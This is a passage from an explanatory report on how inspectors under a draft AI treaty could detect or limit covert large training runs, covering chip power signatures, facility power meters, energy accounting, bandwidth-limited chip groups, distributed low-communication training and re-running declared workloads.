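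The obvious solution is to pool the results and look at how many chips are flagged at once. With no hidden training, about 3,060 of the 100,000 chips would be flagged in any window. If the errors are independent, that number would typically vary by about

√(100,000 × 0.0306 × 0.9694) ≈ 55

The total number of flags can reveal a hidden run even when most individual flags are wrong. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would add around 960 flags, far too many to be due to chance. If a disguise reduced the detection rate to 43%, the run would still add about 400 flags, or seven times the typical variation in the total.

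But the errors probably wouldn't be independent. Chips at one site run much the same software, so a harmless update could make thousands of them look suspicious at once. The inspectors would also need to know the normal error rate very precisely. If it rose from 3% to 4%, it would add 1,000 flags, as many as the hidden run would.

Pooling measurements over time helps with this, because a large training run may occupy the same chips for days or weeks, while random errors shift from chip to chip. Some permitted workloads might always look suspicious, but inspectors could examine each one once and add it to their recordings. Waiting a day would be acceptable for a hidden run on 1,000 chips, which needs about 12 days to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would be too slow for a run on 100,000 chips, which needs only three hours, though a run that big should stand out within minutes.

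### From one chip to a data centre

None of this has been tried at the scale of a real data centre. Kimpson used one chip, as did Gargiulo and Kulp, while Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight in one machine. Kimpson's model was about 180 times smaller than the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, and about 3,000 times smaller than Beam. The other two studies used larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters for training. All three studies used only NVIDIA chips, and Google's TPUs and Huawei's chips might behave differently.

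Large training runs may be easier to catch. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training that was spread across several chips, their classifier still caught at least 99.6% of it, even when it hadn't seen the disguise before. The traffic between the chips gives the classifier another signal to use.

A real operator, though, may serve dozens of models to users whose demand changes throughout the day. The recordings would have to include every one of those workloads, and Kimpson didn't test how much effort that would take. Inspectors also probably won't get a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect such close access to be rare, so they study meters that cover a whole facility.

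The draft treaty creates another difficulty because it allows some training. A classifier would correctly flag a law firm's small fine-tuning job as training, even though the treaty permits it. The inspectors could include permitted fine-tuning in the recordings for a signature check, but the check might then also accept prohibited training. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the recordings that Kimpson's forest learned from, the monitor no longer flagged a separate full fine-tuning run at all.

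Neither method measures how many FLOP a training run has used, which is what the treaty limits. Both would also miss the inference chips in a reinforcement learning system. They therefore seem best suited to chips that an operator has declared will only serve users. Permitted training could run on separate machines, where inspectors can check it more closely, for example by re-running part of the work.

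## What a power meter on a whole facility can show

Putting a probe on each of 100,000 chips means opening every server, so inspectors may have to rely on a meter where electricity enters a rack or the building. Such a meter is as independent of the operator's software as a chip-level probe, but it records much less detail. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect about ten readings a second, a million times fewer than the fastest chip-level probe takes, and each reading is the total power drawn by everything behind the meter.

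### The rhythm of a training run

In each training step, the chips draw a lot of power during the forward and backward passes, then less while they exchange gradients. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is over, so their power draw rises and falls together. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. The 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes about a second and a half per step, so the power at its site would rise and fall about 40 times a minute.

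Chips that run inference have busy and quiet moments too, but they answer different users at different times, so the ups and downs mostly cancel out. Suppose the power of each of 10,000 chips varies by 100 watts:

In step: 10,000 × 100 watts = 1 megawatt

Independently: √10,000 × 100 watts = 10 kilowatts

The facility's total power draw varies a hundred times more when the chips work in step than when they don't. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast as seen from the electricity grid. Conventional data centres run many unrelated tasks and have fairly smooth demand, while training sites produce regular swings that can last as long as the job.

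Steps don't always take about a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured power swings that repeat at intervals from one second to a few tens of seconds, and the largest dips in a trace that Jensen and colleagues used come about 22 seconds apart. Kimpson, Baker and Graham search for rhythms that repeat every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so their current method would miss some real runs. Inspectors could look for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of data.

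### Following a rhythm that drifts

A real training run's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm that drifts. Every step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. The obvious test, looking for one frequency at which the power swings unusually strongly, therefore fails on real runs.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore use a tracking method from sonar, which astronomers also use to search for gravitational waves. It works on five minutes of readings at a time:

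1. Software cuts the readings into 36 overlapping pieces, each 16 seconds long.
2. In each piece, it measures how strongly the power swings at 23 different frequencies.
3. It scores each frequency by comparing it with the typical one in that piece. The score is a logarithm, so a frequency ten times as strong as the typical one scores about 2.3.
4. It chooses one frequency from each piece to make a path with the highest possible total. Every move to a neighbouring frequency costs 1 point, and longer jumps cost proportionally more.
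5. It divides the path's total by the number of pieces and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

A drifting training rhythm scores well because its strength outweighs the points lost on the small moves needed to follow it. Inference also has strong frequencies in some pieces, but they differ from piece to piece, so a path that follows them loses points on jumps. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

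### How well it works

The researchers tested the tracker on simulated sites where either one large training run or inference accounted for 90% of the AI computing load, measured by peak power. A few small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. They set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm.

When the operator didn't try to hide the runs, the tracker detected every run with little or moderate drift and 96% of those with the most drift tested. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

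The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as bad, because it cancels out a rhythm that repeats once a second.

Suitable meters already exist. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the systems in grid control rooms traditionally update only every one to five seconds, but many utilities also have synchronised meters that report 30 or more times a second. A fast meter would be better, because a slow one can show a load swinging at the wrong rate. In October 2024, a Texas meter taking 30 readings a second showed a cryptocurrency mine's load swinging about 7.5 times a second, while a faster recorder showed the true rate was about 23. A meter taking two readings a second, with no filter to remove fast swings, could make the same load appear to swing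 about once a second, like a training load.

### When the operator tries to hide

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the tracker detected at least 95% of recordings at 43 of them. Only an extremely irregular training schedule hid most recordings, and the most effective version hid 73% of five-minute recordings.

But a big training run lasts for days or months, so inspectors can combine the evidence from many recordings. For each one, they work out p, the share of honest recordings that look at least as much like training, and multiply a running score by

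1 / (2√p)

If only 1% of recordings from honest sites look as suspicious as the new one (p = 0.01), the score is multiplied by 5. A typical honest recording, with p = 0.5, reduces it by about 30%. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000, which takes five recordings in a row at p = 0.01, or 25 minutes. If the recordings are independent, an honest site has at most a 0.1% chance of ever setting off the alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the alarm sounded three times.

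This method caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. More time probably wouldn't help much with the other 13%, because for nearly all of those runs the evidence wasn't growing on average.

The disguise also makes training less efficient. In one experiment, a model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more computation to become as good as it would have with a normal schedule. Tuning the training settings to suit the irregular schedule only reduced this to 81%. Another version of the disguise needed 267% more computation, and the tracker caught every run that used it within six hours.

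If that penalty applied at larger scales, a hidden run on 1,000 H100s would take about 23 days instead of 12. But the test model was a thousandth the size of the 30-billion-parameter one, and the researchers say the penalty at frontier scale is an open question.

In most of these tests, the hidden run was also the site's main workload. Finding 1,000 training chips among 100,000 would be much harder. Under the earlier assumptions, the training chips' combined power draw would swing by 100 kilowatts, while the draw of the other 99,000 would vary by about 31 kilowatts if each chip varied independently, or about 89 kilowatts if they varied together in groups of eight. The training run might still stand out because its regular swings concentrate their power at one frequency, but nobody has tested this. Separate meters on each row of racks would help, since a hidden run would make up more of the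 reading for any row it used.

### Simulated sites and real ones

All the power traces came from a computer model. For training, the researchers mostly followed Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Based on published measurements, that paper assumes that each cycle lasts about a second and that the busy phase takes up 55–80% of it. Ko and Zhu couldn't check the model closely because companies keep facility-wide power data secret.

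Kimpson, Baker and Graham had to design the simulated inference themselves and haven't compared it with measured traces. They deliberately made it noisy, which should make the test harder, but the 1% false-alarm rate applies to real sites only if their inference resembles the simulation. Like the signature check, the tracker would need clean recordings from the actual site to set its threshold.

Rhythms in a data centre's power use can be visible from outside, but they can be hard to interpret. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) studied about a year of grid records from a 100-megawatt data centre in Dominion Energy's territory. Its load caused swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a nearby power line, which at first looked like a fault in the grid. The load repeated every 1.4 seconds in summer 2024 and every 2.5 seconds about a year later.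 Its most common rhythm was once every five seconds, which is too slow for the tracker's current settings.

Mishra and colleagues don't identify the computing work behind these rhythms. An inspector with the same records would have good reason to ask the operator about them, but couldn't conclude that anyone was training a model.

Training isn't the only thing that can produce a rhythm in power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a non-AI program that repeats a calculation, a power controller that switches up and down, and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Three more elaborate detectors each labelled at least 97% of these recordings as training. A better detector wouldn't solve the problem, because no meter can distinguish between two loads that produce the same power trace.

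Inspectors could keep a list of the harmless rhythms at each site and ignore them, as astronomers do with interference in gravitational-wave detectors. But they would need access to the hardware to make the list, and an operator who knew its contents could exploit it.

### Batteries and power smoothing

A site can also lose its rhythm for an innocent reason, such as complying with a utility's limit on power swings. Large swings can damage generators, so utilities are starting to restrict them. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits swings to 10 megawatts over a range of frequencies that includes the usual training rhythm. The 28-megawatt swing in the 50,000-GPU example would be far over that limit.

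Operators of large training sites therefore have good reason to smooth their power draw. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that uses batteries and other components in each rack to spread sudden changes in power over 30 seconds or more. NVIDIA has added smoothing features to its recent GB200 systems, including a minimum power level that a chip maintains when it would otherwise draw less.

In the simulations, smoothing that halved the power swing near the training rhythm barely affected detection, but smoothing that removed at least 90% of the swing near the middle of the search range cut detection to between 45% and 63%. A battery large enough to flatten the load completely would leave no swing for a meter at the building's entrance to detect.

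Inspectors could respond by putting the meter between the battery and the chips. They could also meter the battery itself, since it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either method works well if the site has one big battery. If there is a battery in every rack, inspectors need a meter in every rack and lose much of the convenience of measuring the whole building.

### How much computation could be hidden

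The treaty limits how much computation a training run uses, so inspectors would also like to know whether a site did more computation than its operator declared. Every operation takes energy, and a power meter can measure the total precisely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation that total can rule out.

The difficulty is that an operation doesn't have a fixed energy cost. It depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the numbers themselves, because multiplying zeros flips fewer switches inside the chip. Inspectors have to accept any energy total that the declared work could honestly have produced. If the work actually used less than that, the operator can spend the difference on something else:

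H ≤ [(a − b) × D + U] / c

- H is the number of hidden operations.
- D is the number of declared operations.
- a and b are the most and the least energy that a declared operation could use.
- U is the uncertainty about the energy used by everything else, such as fans and idle circuits.
- c is the least energy that a hidden operation could use.

The researchers measured these quantities on NVIDIA A100s, an older chip that can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. They assumed that inspectors can confirm the number format of the declared work. Suppose the operator declares 131 trillion operations per second, or 42% of capacity. At 2.19 trillionths of a joule each (a), they would use 287 joules per second, but at 1.10 trillionths (b) they would use only 144. That leaves 143 joules unexplained, and U adds another 41. If a hidden operation uses 0.51 trillionths of a joule (c),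 then:

H = 184 joules ÷ 0.51 trillionths of a joule ≈ 361 trillion operations per second

That is 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity here means top speed in the declared 16-bit format, and hidden work could use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so the smaller of the two limits applies. The table applies the A100 measurements to other levels of declared work, with all amounts given as multiples of capacity.

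| Declared work | Limit from energy | Limit from time | Hidden work that inspectors can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is a chip a little under half busy, because it has both a lot of unexplained energy and a lot of free time. The calculation leaves no room for hidden work on a fully busy chip, but it assumes that the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm.

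The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit. It assumes that everything favours the cheater at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. To see how much a cheater could actually hide, the researchers built a schedule that passed the energy test while hiding work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity, which is already a lot of computation to miss. The true worst case for an A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

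### What would tighten the limit

Inspectors can do better if they know more. Each row in this table keeps the conditions above it and adds one.

| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work they can't rule out, as a multiple of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work uses, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
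| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use, and not cold, the whole time | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage and so the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues say inspectors have no usable way to check this yet, and that without one the limit stays at around 1. They also had to assume that the inspectors' hardware uses nearly the same energy as the operator's. That was true of the few A100s they compared, but might not be true of different kinds of chip.

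The third row gives the next big improvement, which depends on an assumption about what the cheater wants to compute. The two workloads used about five times as much energy per operation as multiplying zeros, the arithmetic that uses the least energy on the chip. It's reasonable to think that useful work takes more energy than that, but the researchers don't claim that all useful work takes as much as their two examples.

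These figures are for single chips and use energy readings from the chips' own counters. A meter on a building would also include cooling and losses in power conversion, which would add uncertainty. The researchers don't yet have a version of the formula for a whole facility. If the strictest figure applied to a site with 100,000 chips, the hidden capacity would equal about 5,900 chips, enough for a prohibited training run within days.

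### A pattern and an amount

A meter's readings can reveal nearly all undisguised training runs, but they can't rule out hidden work equal to the chip's entire capacity. The results differ because the tracker, which detects the training runs, uses the order of the readings and not their total, while the energy test uses only the total.

A site that draws a steady 150 megawatts for an hour uses 150 megawatt-hours, and so does a site that alternates between 170 and 130 megawatts every half second for an hour. The energy test would give the same result for both, but the tracker would flag the second site. This pattern wouldn't show how many operations the second site did, because power is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy each one uses, and the meter measures only the product.

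Like the chip-level detectors, the tracker can't distinguish a permitted training run from a prohibited one. An operator who used spare chips to generate training data with an existing model might not produce a rhythm, and the energy test would put only a loose limit on how much data they generated.

If a site is only supposed to run inference, a persistent training rhythm in its power draw is a good reason to send inspectors inside, as long as they have already ruled out the site's harmless rhythms and know where its batteries are.

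## Limiting the network so that chips can answer queries but not train

Sensors can only reveal training that has already started. Inspectors could instead make operators wire a site so that its chips can answer users but are very bad at training a model together. The operator divides the chips into groups, keeping the fast links within each group but giving each group only a very slow link to everything else.

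In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed an early version in which manufacturers would lock chips into fixed sets. Scher and Thiergart used networking equipment to adapt the idea to chips that companies already own. In their example, each group has 128 H100s that exchange data at 400 gigabits per second or more, while the link out of the group carries one megabit per second, slower than most home internet connections.

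### What has to cross the link

In ordinary training, the groups exchange gradients at every step. A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each. A link at the draft treaty's 25-gigabit cutoff for a single cluster carries 3.125 gigabytes per second:

140 gigabytes ÷ 3.125 gigabytes per second ≈ 45 seconds

That is the time in one direction only. Each step of a large training run often takes only a few seconds. At one megabit per second, the same transfer would take 13 days.

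Sending answers to users takes very little bandwidth by comparison. A site serving 10,000 users at 100 tokens per second each would generate a million tokens per second. At about four bytes per token of text, it would send out only 4 megabytes per second.

Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. During training, each group of chips would have to send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second. The same group reading users' prompts at full speed would take in about 85 kilobytes per second, or 1.5 million times less. A one-megabit-per-second connection carries 125 kilobytes per second, a little more than the prompts need.

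*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), which Scher supervised, tested the idea on four A100 chips in two machines. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second of traffic between the machines, while answering questions produced about 10 kilobytes per second.

### Why the size of a group matters

A slow link does nothing to stop training inside a group. At the speed the draft treaty assumes, 128 H100s would reach its reporting threshold in less than a day:

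128 × 990 trillion ≈ 1.27 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.27 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 79,000 seconds, or 22 hours

The table shows how long a group would need if it never used its outside link. The last row is for a rack of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips, also running at half their top 8-bit speed.

| Group | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years | 1,000 years |
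| 128 H100s | 22 hours | 9 days | 3 months | 125 years |
| 1,024 H100s | 3 hours | 27 hours | 11 days | 16 years |
| 72 GB200s | 17 hours | 7 days | 10 weeks | 98 years |

Limiting groups to 128 chips would therefore make it very hard to repeat Grok 4's training run, but it would enforce the draft treaty only weakly. A site with 100,000 H100s would have about 780 groups, and each group could exceed the treaty's limit on post-training in nine days without sending any unusual traffic over the link.

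Groups of 16 chips would fit the treaty's limits better, but they are too small for the biggest models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision (810 gigabytes) with some room for users' conversations. A model with 6 trillion parameters needs 6,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. Scher and Thiergart prefer larger groups because these serve users more efficiently.

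Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes making each group of chips just large enough to run the biggest permitted model. The company hopes to build such a system. The paper estimates that Anthropic's Fable has 6 trillion parameters and puts each copy on one rack of 72 GB200s, which has 13,500 gigabytes of fast memory in total.

This also limits the size of the models that a group can train. Training takes about 8 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter. At 8 bytes, the rack could train a model with about 1.7 trillion parameters in its fast memory, less than a third the size of the one it can run. To train anything much larger, the operator would have to spread the model over several racks and send data through the slow links at every training step.

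### How inspectors would check the wiring

Scher and Thiergart propose installing network equipment that has a physical switch with slow and fast positions. Cameras would watch the switches, and inspectors would visit at random to look for changes. Someone would also have to monitor the supply of cables and network equipment, in case an operator swapped a slow part for a fast one that looked the same.

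The inspectors wouldn't need to see any code, parameters or user data. This is a big advantage over the signature check, which requires temporary access to the code. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years to develop, because the hardware changes are modest and inspectors can check them in person or with cameras.

The difficult part is proving that a group of chips has no other connection to the outside. A hidden radio running at 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for groups to train together. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each group inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Lucid would have inspectors open the servers at the start to look for undeclared wireless parts. Two rival governments could also each install a device to slow the link, with the two connected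 in series, so that neither had to trust the other's equipment. Baker and colleagues face the same problem of hidden connections with devices that record network traffic, and suggest physical barriers, sensors and cameras.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype had none of this protection. It ran as software on the operator's own machines, and they acknowledge that an average developer could fake its readings.

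Slow links also make it hard to load a model. At one megabit per second, copying Llama 3.1 405B into a group would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow the fast position occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. But groups could also exchange training updates during these periods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the model through a server that the inspectors trust, which would check that the model was permitted. Loading only requires fast traffic into the group, so the link out could stay slow.

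The limits are also easy to remove. Scher and Thiergart see some benefit in this, because governments could restore the fast links if large training runs became safe. But a country that left the agreement could restore them too, and would then have a working training site much sooner than if it had to buy new chips.

### Training with little communication

The arithmetic so far assumes that groups exchange full gradients at every step. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in its online commentary on the draft treaty, says that slow cables would allow inference but not training "using the algorithms of 2025". That qualification matters because researchers have been working hard to reduce the communication that training needs.

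The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training:

1. Each group holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone on its own data, often for a hundred steps or more.
2. It calculates how far each parameter has moved.
3. It compresses these changes and sends them to the other groups.
4. Every group applies the average change and starts again.

Exchanging the changes only once every 100 steps and compressing them 100-fold cuts the traffic by a factor of 10,000. Scher and Thiergart allowed for this when they chose their limit. Training Llama 3.1 405B would then need 13.1 megabytes per second, so at 125 kilobytes per second it would still be about 100 times slower.

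Developers have used methods like these to train increasingly large models over the internet. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the draft treaty's reporting threshold. Psyche Consilience has 40 billion parameters. In the largest run described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), developers trained a model with 72 billion parameters on computers that anyone could contribute. The model's test results were competitive with models of similar size from ordinary data centres, although the models differed in their training data and methods.

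*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the Covenant computers spent 94.5% of their time computing and compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. This suggests that communication was no longer the main obstacle at this size.

Rahman used published results to simulate much larger secret runs. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, so its owner wouldn't have to register it under the draft treaty. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, and a run can last up to two years. The efficiency in the table is the share of the computation still useful after the losses from training at separate sites.

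| Size of run after those losses (FLOP) | Sites | Efficiency | Hardware cost | Computation an ordinary data centre would need for an equally good model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 80% | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 60% | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 37% | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 15% | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
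| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 39% | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Most of the lost efficiency comes from averaging. Copies that train on different data drift apart, and the average of two good sets of changes can be worse than either. Compression lowers efficiency by only about 1%. Unlike the other runs in the table, the largest run splits each copy of the model between two sites, and its copies exchange changes every 3 steps instead of every 18 or 19.

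The last column also includes the loss from limited memory. Small sites can't hold a model of the best size, so they have to train a smaller one for much longer than is efficient. With both losses, the largest run does about 12 times as much computation as an ordinary data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

So a secret training run just above the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit would be cheap, while one at the frontier would be very expensive. These costs are projections, and those for larger runs go well beyond anything developers have tried. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but predicts that the developers doing it probably won't gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade. This is less reassuring if the developer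 is a government, because it might already own the chips.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* acknowledges that the definition of a cluster in Scher and colleagues' draft left a loophole for training across many small sites. Rahman would close part of it by limiting a site's memory as well as its computing power. Fifty A100s have about the same computing power as 16 H100s but three times the memory, which makes them better for this kind of training. The draft now counts memory too, and requires registration above 1,280 gigabytes. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic if this isn't enough, though a competent cheater might be able to disguise it.

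### Would one megabit per second be slow enough?

The secret sites in Rahman's simulation have links 100 times as fast as Scher and Thiergart would allow in a monitored facility, so the simulation doesn't show that their limit would fail. The next table gives the time needed to send a 70-billion-parameter model's changes in one direction.

| Speed of the link | Uncompressed (140 gigabytes) | Compressed 100-fold (1.4 gigabytes) |
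|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 45 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| 8 megabits per second | 39 hours | 23 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 13 days | 3 hours |

The longer the groups can work alone, the less the slowest link would delay training. If they had to exchange changes every ten minutes, training would take about 19 times as long. If they could wait three hours between exchanges, the link wouldn't slow training, provided they kept computing during the transfer.

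A group of 128 H100s would take a little under two hours to run 500 steps of four million tokens each with this model. With an exchange after every 500 steps, training would take less than twice as long as normal. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart review, 500 steps between exchanges worked well for a model with 150 million parameters but less well for one with 1.1 billion. Nobody knows how well it would work for a 70-billion-parameter model, especially if hundreds of groups each used such large batches. The hundredfold slowdown is therefore much less certain for medium-sized models than for Llama 3.1 405B.

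Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested DiLoCo, exchanging changes to the model every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which their alarm, set at 1 megabyte per second, easily detected. But they used only a basic version of DiLoCo. If the changes to their 8-billion-parameter model were compressed 100-fold, they would come to 160 megabytes, which could cross the link in under three minutes without exceeding the alarm's threshold.

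An operator could also split one model between groups, so that the first group runs the first few layers and passes its results to the next. This is called pipeline parallelism. The groups don't need to hold the whole model, but they have to send a long list of numbers for every token. Scher and Thiergart assume 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each:

1,000,000 bits per second ÷ (5,000 × 16 bits) = 12.5 tokens per second

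Even with 100-fold compression, that is only 1,250 tokens per second, while Llama 3.1 405B trained at about 2.6 million tokens per second. But pipelines have worked over faster links. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one such public run with 7.5 billion parameters, and notes that communication shrinks relative to computation as models grow.

Lucid would make pipelining harder by sending every request to a randomly chosen group, so that one group couldn't reliably pass its results to the next. The design's estimate, from an analysis by Anthropic's Claude, is that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long. Nobody has built or attacked the system yet, and the slowdown might be as small as 25-fold if the operator could choose which groups shared a router.

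### Reinforcement learning needs much less traffic

Most chips in a reinforcement learning system generate attempts at tasks, and those attempts are only text. 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B would produce about 17 kilobytes of text per second by Scher and Thiergart's figures, well within their network limit.

The group also needs regular updates to the model. Sending the whole model would take 75 days, but sending a LoRA adapter with 0.3% as many parameters (about 2.4 gigabytes) would take around five and a half hours. The attempts would come from a slightly outdated model, which could make learning less efficient.

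*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a developer could use its monitored chips to generate attempts at tasks and a small number of hidden chips to calculate updates to the model. If 5% of the chips were hidden, the other 95% would never have to exchange gradients. The post concludes that limits on communication alone might barely slow this kind of training. Inspectors could make such training harder by also checking that the monitored chips' answers came from the declared model.

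Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning and LoRA among the cases they haven't tested. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern, that slow links would not affect most of the work of making a new model if most of that work were generating its training data. Baker and colleagues think that locking some chips into fixed sets could help enforce a rule that covers only training. But they consider dividing training from inference too coarse for most of the rules they study, partly because generating data may become a larger part of training.

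### Users who need a faster link

A limit designed for short text conversations may be too low for other services. Lucid estimates that its rack could process at most 450,000 prompt tokens per second. Even at 17 bits per token, delivering them that fast would take nearly eight times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart's limit allows. Under the limit, a single prompt of a million tokens at the same encoding would take 17 seconds to arrive.

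Long conversations add to the load. The cached results of a conversation take up far more space than its text, so the operator would have to either keep them in one group of chips or resend the conversation and process it again elsewhere. Lucid's random routing would require resending and reprocessing the conversation for every request. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test caching.

They also tested images and video. Generating one image every two seconds caused peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second, which is below their own limit of 1 megabyte per second but more than five times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Five-second video clips needed less bandwidth because each one took so long to generate. A busy commercial service would send much more data. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many groups of chips to text and watching the others more closely.

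Lucid expects requests with many images to need 30 to 60 megabytes per second for each rack, so it recommends a limit of one gigabit per second, 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's limit. At 60 megabytes per second, an operator could send a group all of Llama 3.1 405B in under four hours by disguising the parameters as images or video. The limit on traffic out of the group could stay much lower if the model only wrote text.

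AI agents would also need changes. A group of chips with a slow, restricted link can't browse the web or download software, so under Lucid's plan separate computers would do so and send back the results. Lucid considers this the most burdensome requirement for developers.

### Slower chips

Governments could also limit the speed of the chips themselves. If inspectors could restrict H100s to a tenth of their normal arithmetic speed, a group of 128 would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Reading prompts would slow down about as much as training, but writing answers might slow down less, because memory speed is often the limit there.

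Limiting memory bandwidth instead would slow the writing of answers a lot but leave much of the arithmetic in training unaffected, so it's a poor way to prevent training while still letting chips answer queries.

Scher and Thiergart recommend starting work early on chips that can only run models. A speed limit on existing chips would be hard to enforce. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would slow themselves down unless they regularly received confirmation that they were following the rules, but doubt that the security features in today's chips could withstand a determined government.

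## Declared workloads, re-running them and accounting for every chip-hour

A slow link limits how a group of chips can work with its neighbours, but inspectors still don't know what the group is computing. They could require the operator to declare every job and then check the declarations. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit developed this idea for rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters held in the chip's memory, and developers would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would take snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run each came from.

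Later versions rely less on the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues point out that lone researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading hardware companies, and that replacing four million H100s with something safer would cost about $120 billion. They would therefore put the monitoring devices outside the chips. Scher and Thiergart would combine declarations with other evidence, so that inspectors re-run only the work they can't clear more easily.

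### The method step by step

1. The operator records every job. For training, the record contains the code, the data, the random seeds and regular copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. For inference, it contains the model, the prompts and the answers. The operator also gives inspectors a hash of each record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the record later.
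2. Devices called network taps, in cases that show any tampering, copy random samples of the data that passes between machines.
3. Inspectors pick parts of the declared work at random and run them again in a facility that both sides trust. The results have to match the declaration and the samples from the taps.
4. Inspectors add up the chip-hours that the confirmed work needed and subtract them from the chip-hours the site had available. The site passes if the remainder is too small for a prohibited run.

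The taps are the least developed part. A connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap can keep only a fraction of the traffic. Connections between chips in the same server, or between a chip and its memory, are about ten times faster and much harder to tap. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has worked out how to prove from tapped data that a cluster ran only the declared program.

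*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks, but it explicitly excludes the problem of chips the operator never declared. For now, taps would mainly support re-running declared workloads, because an operator can't easily invent intermediate results once a tap has recorded some of the real ones.

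### How much work inspectors need to re-run

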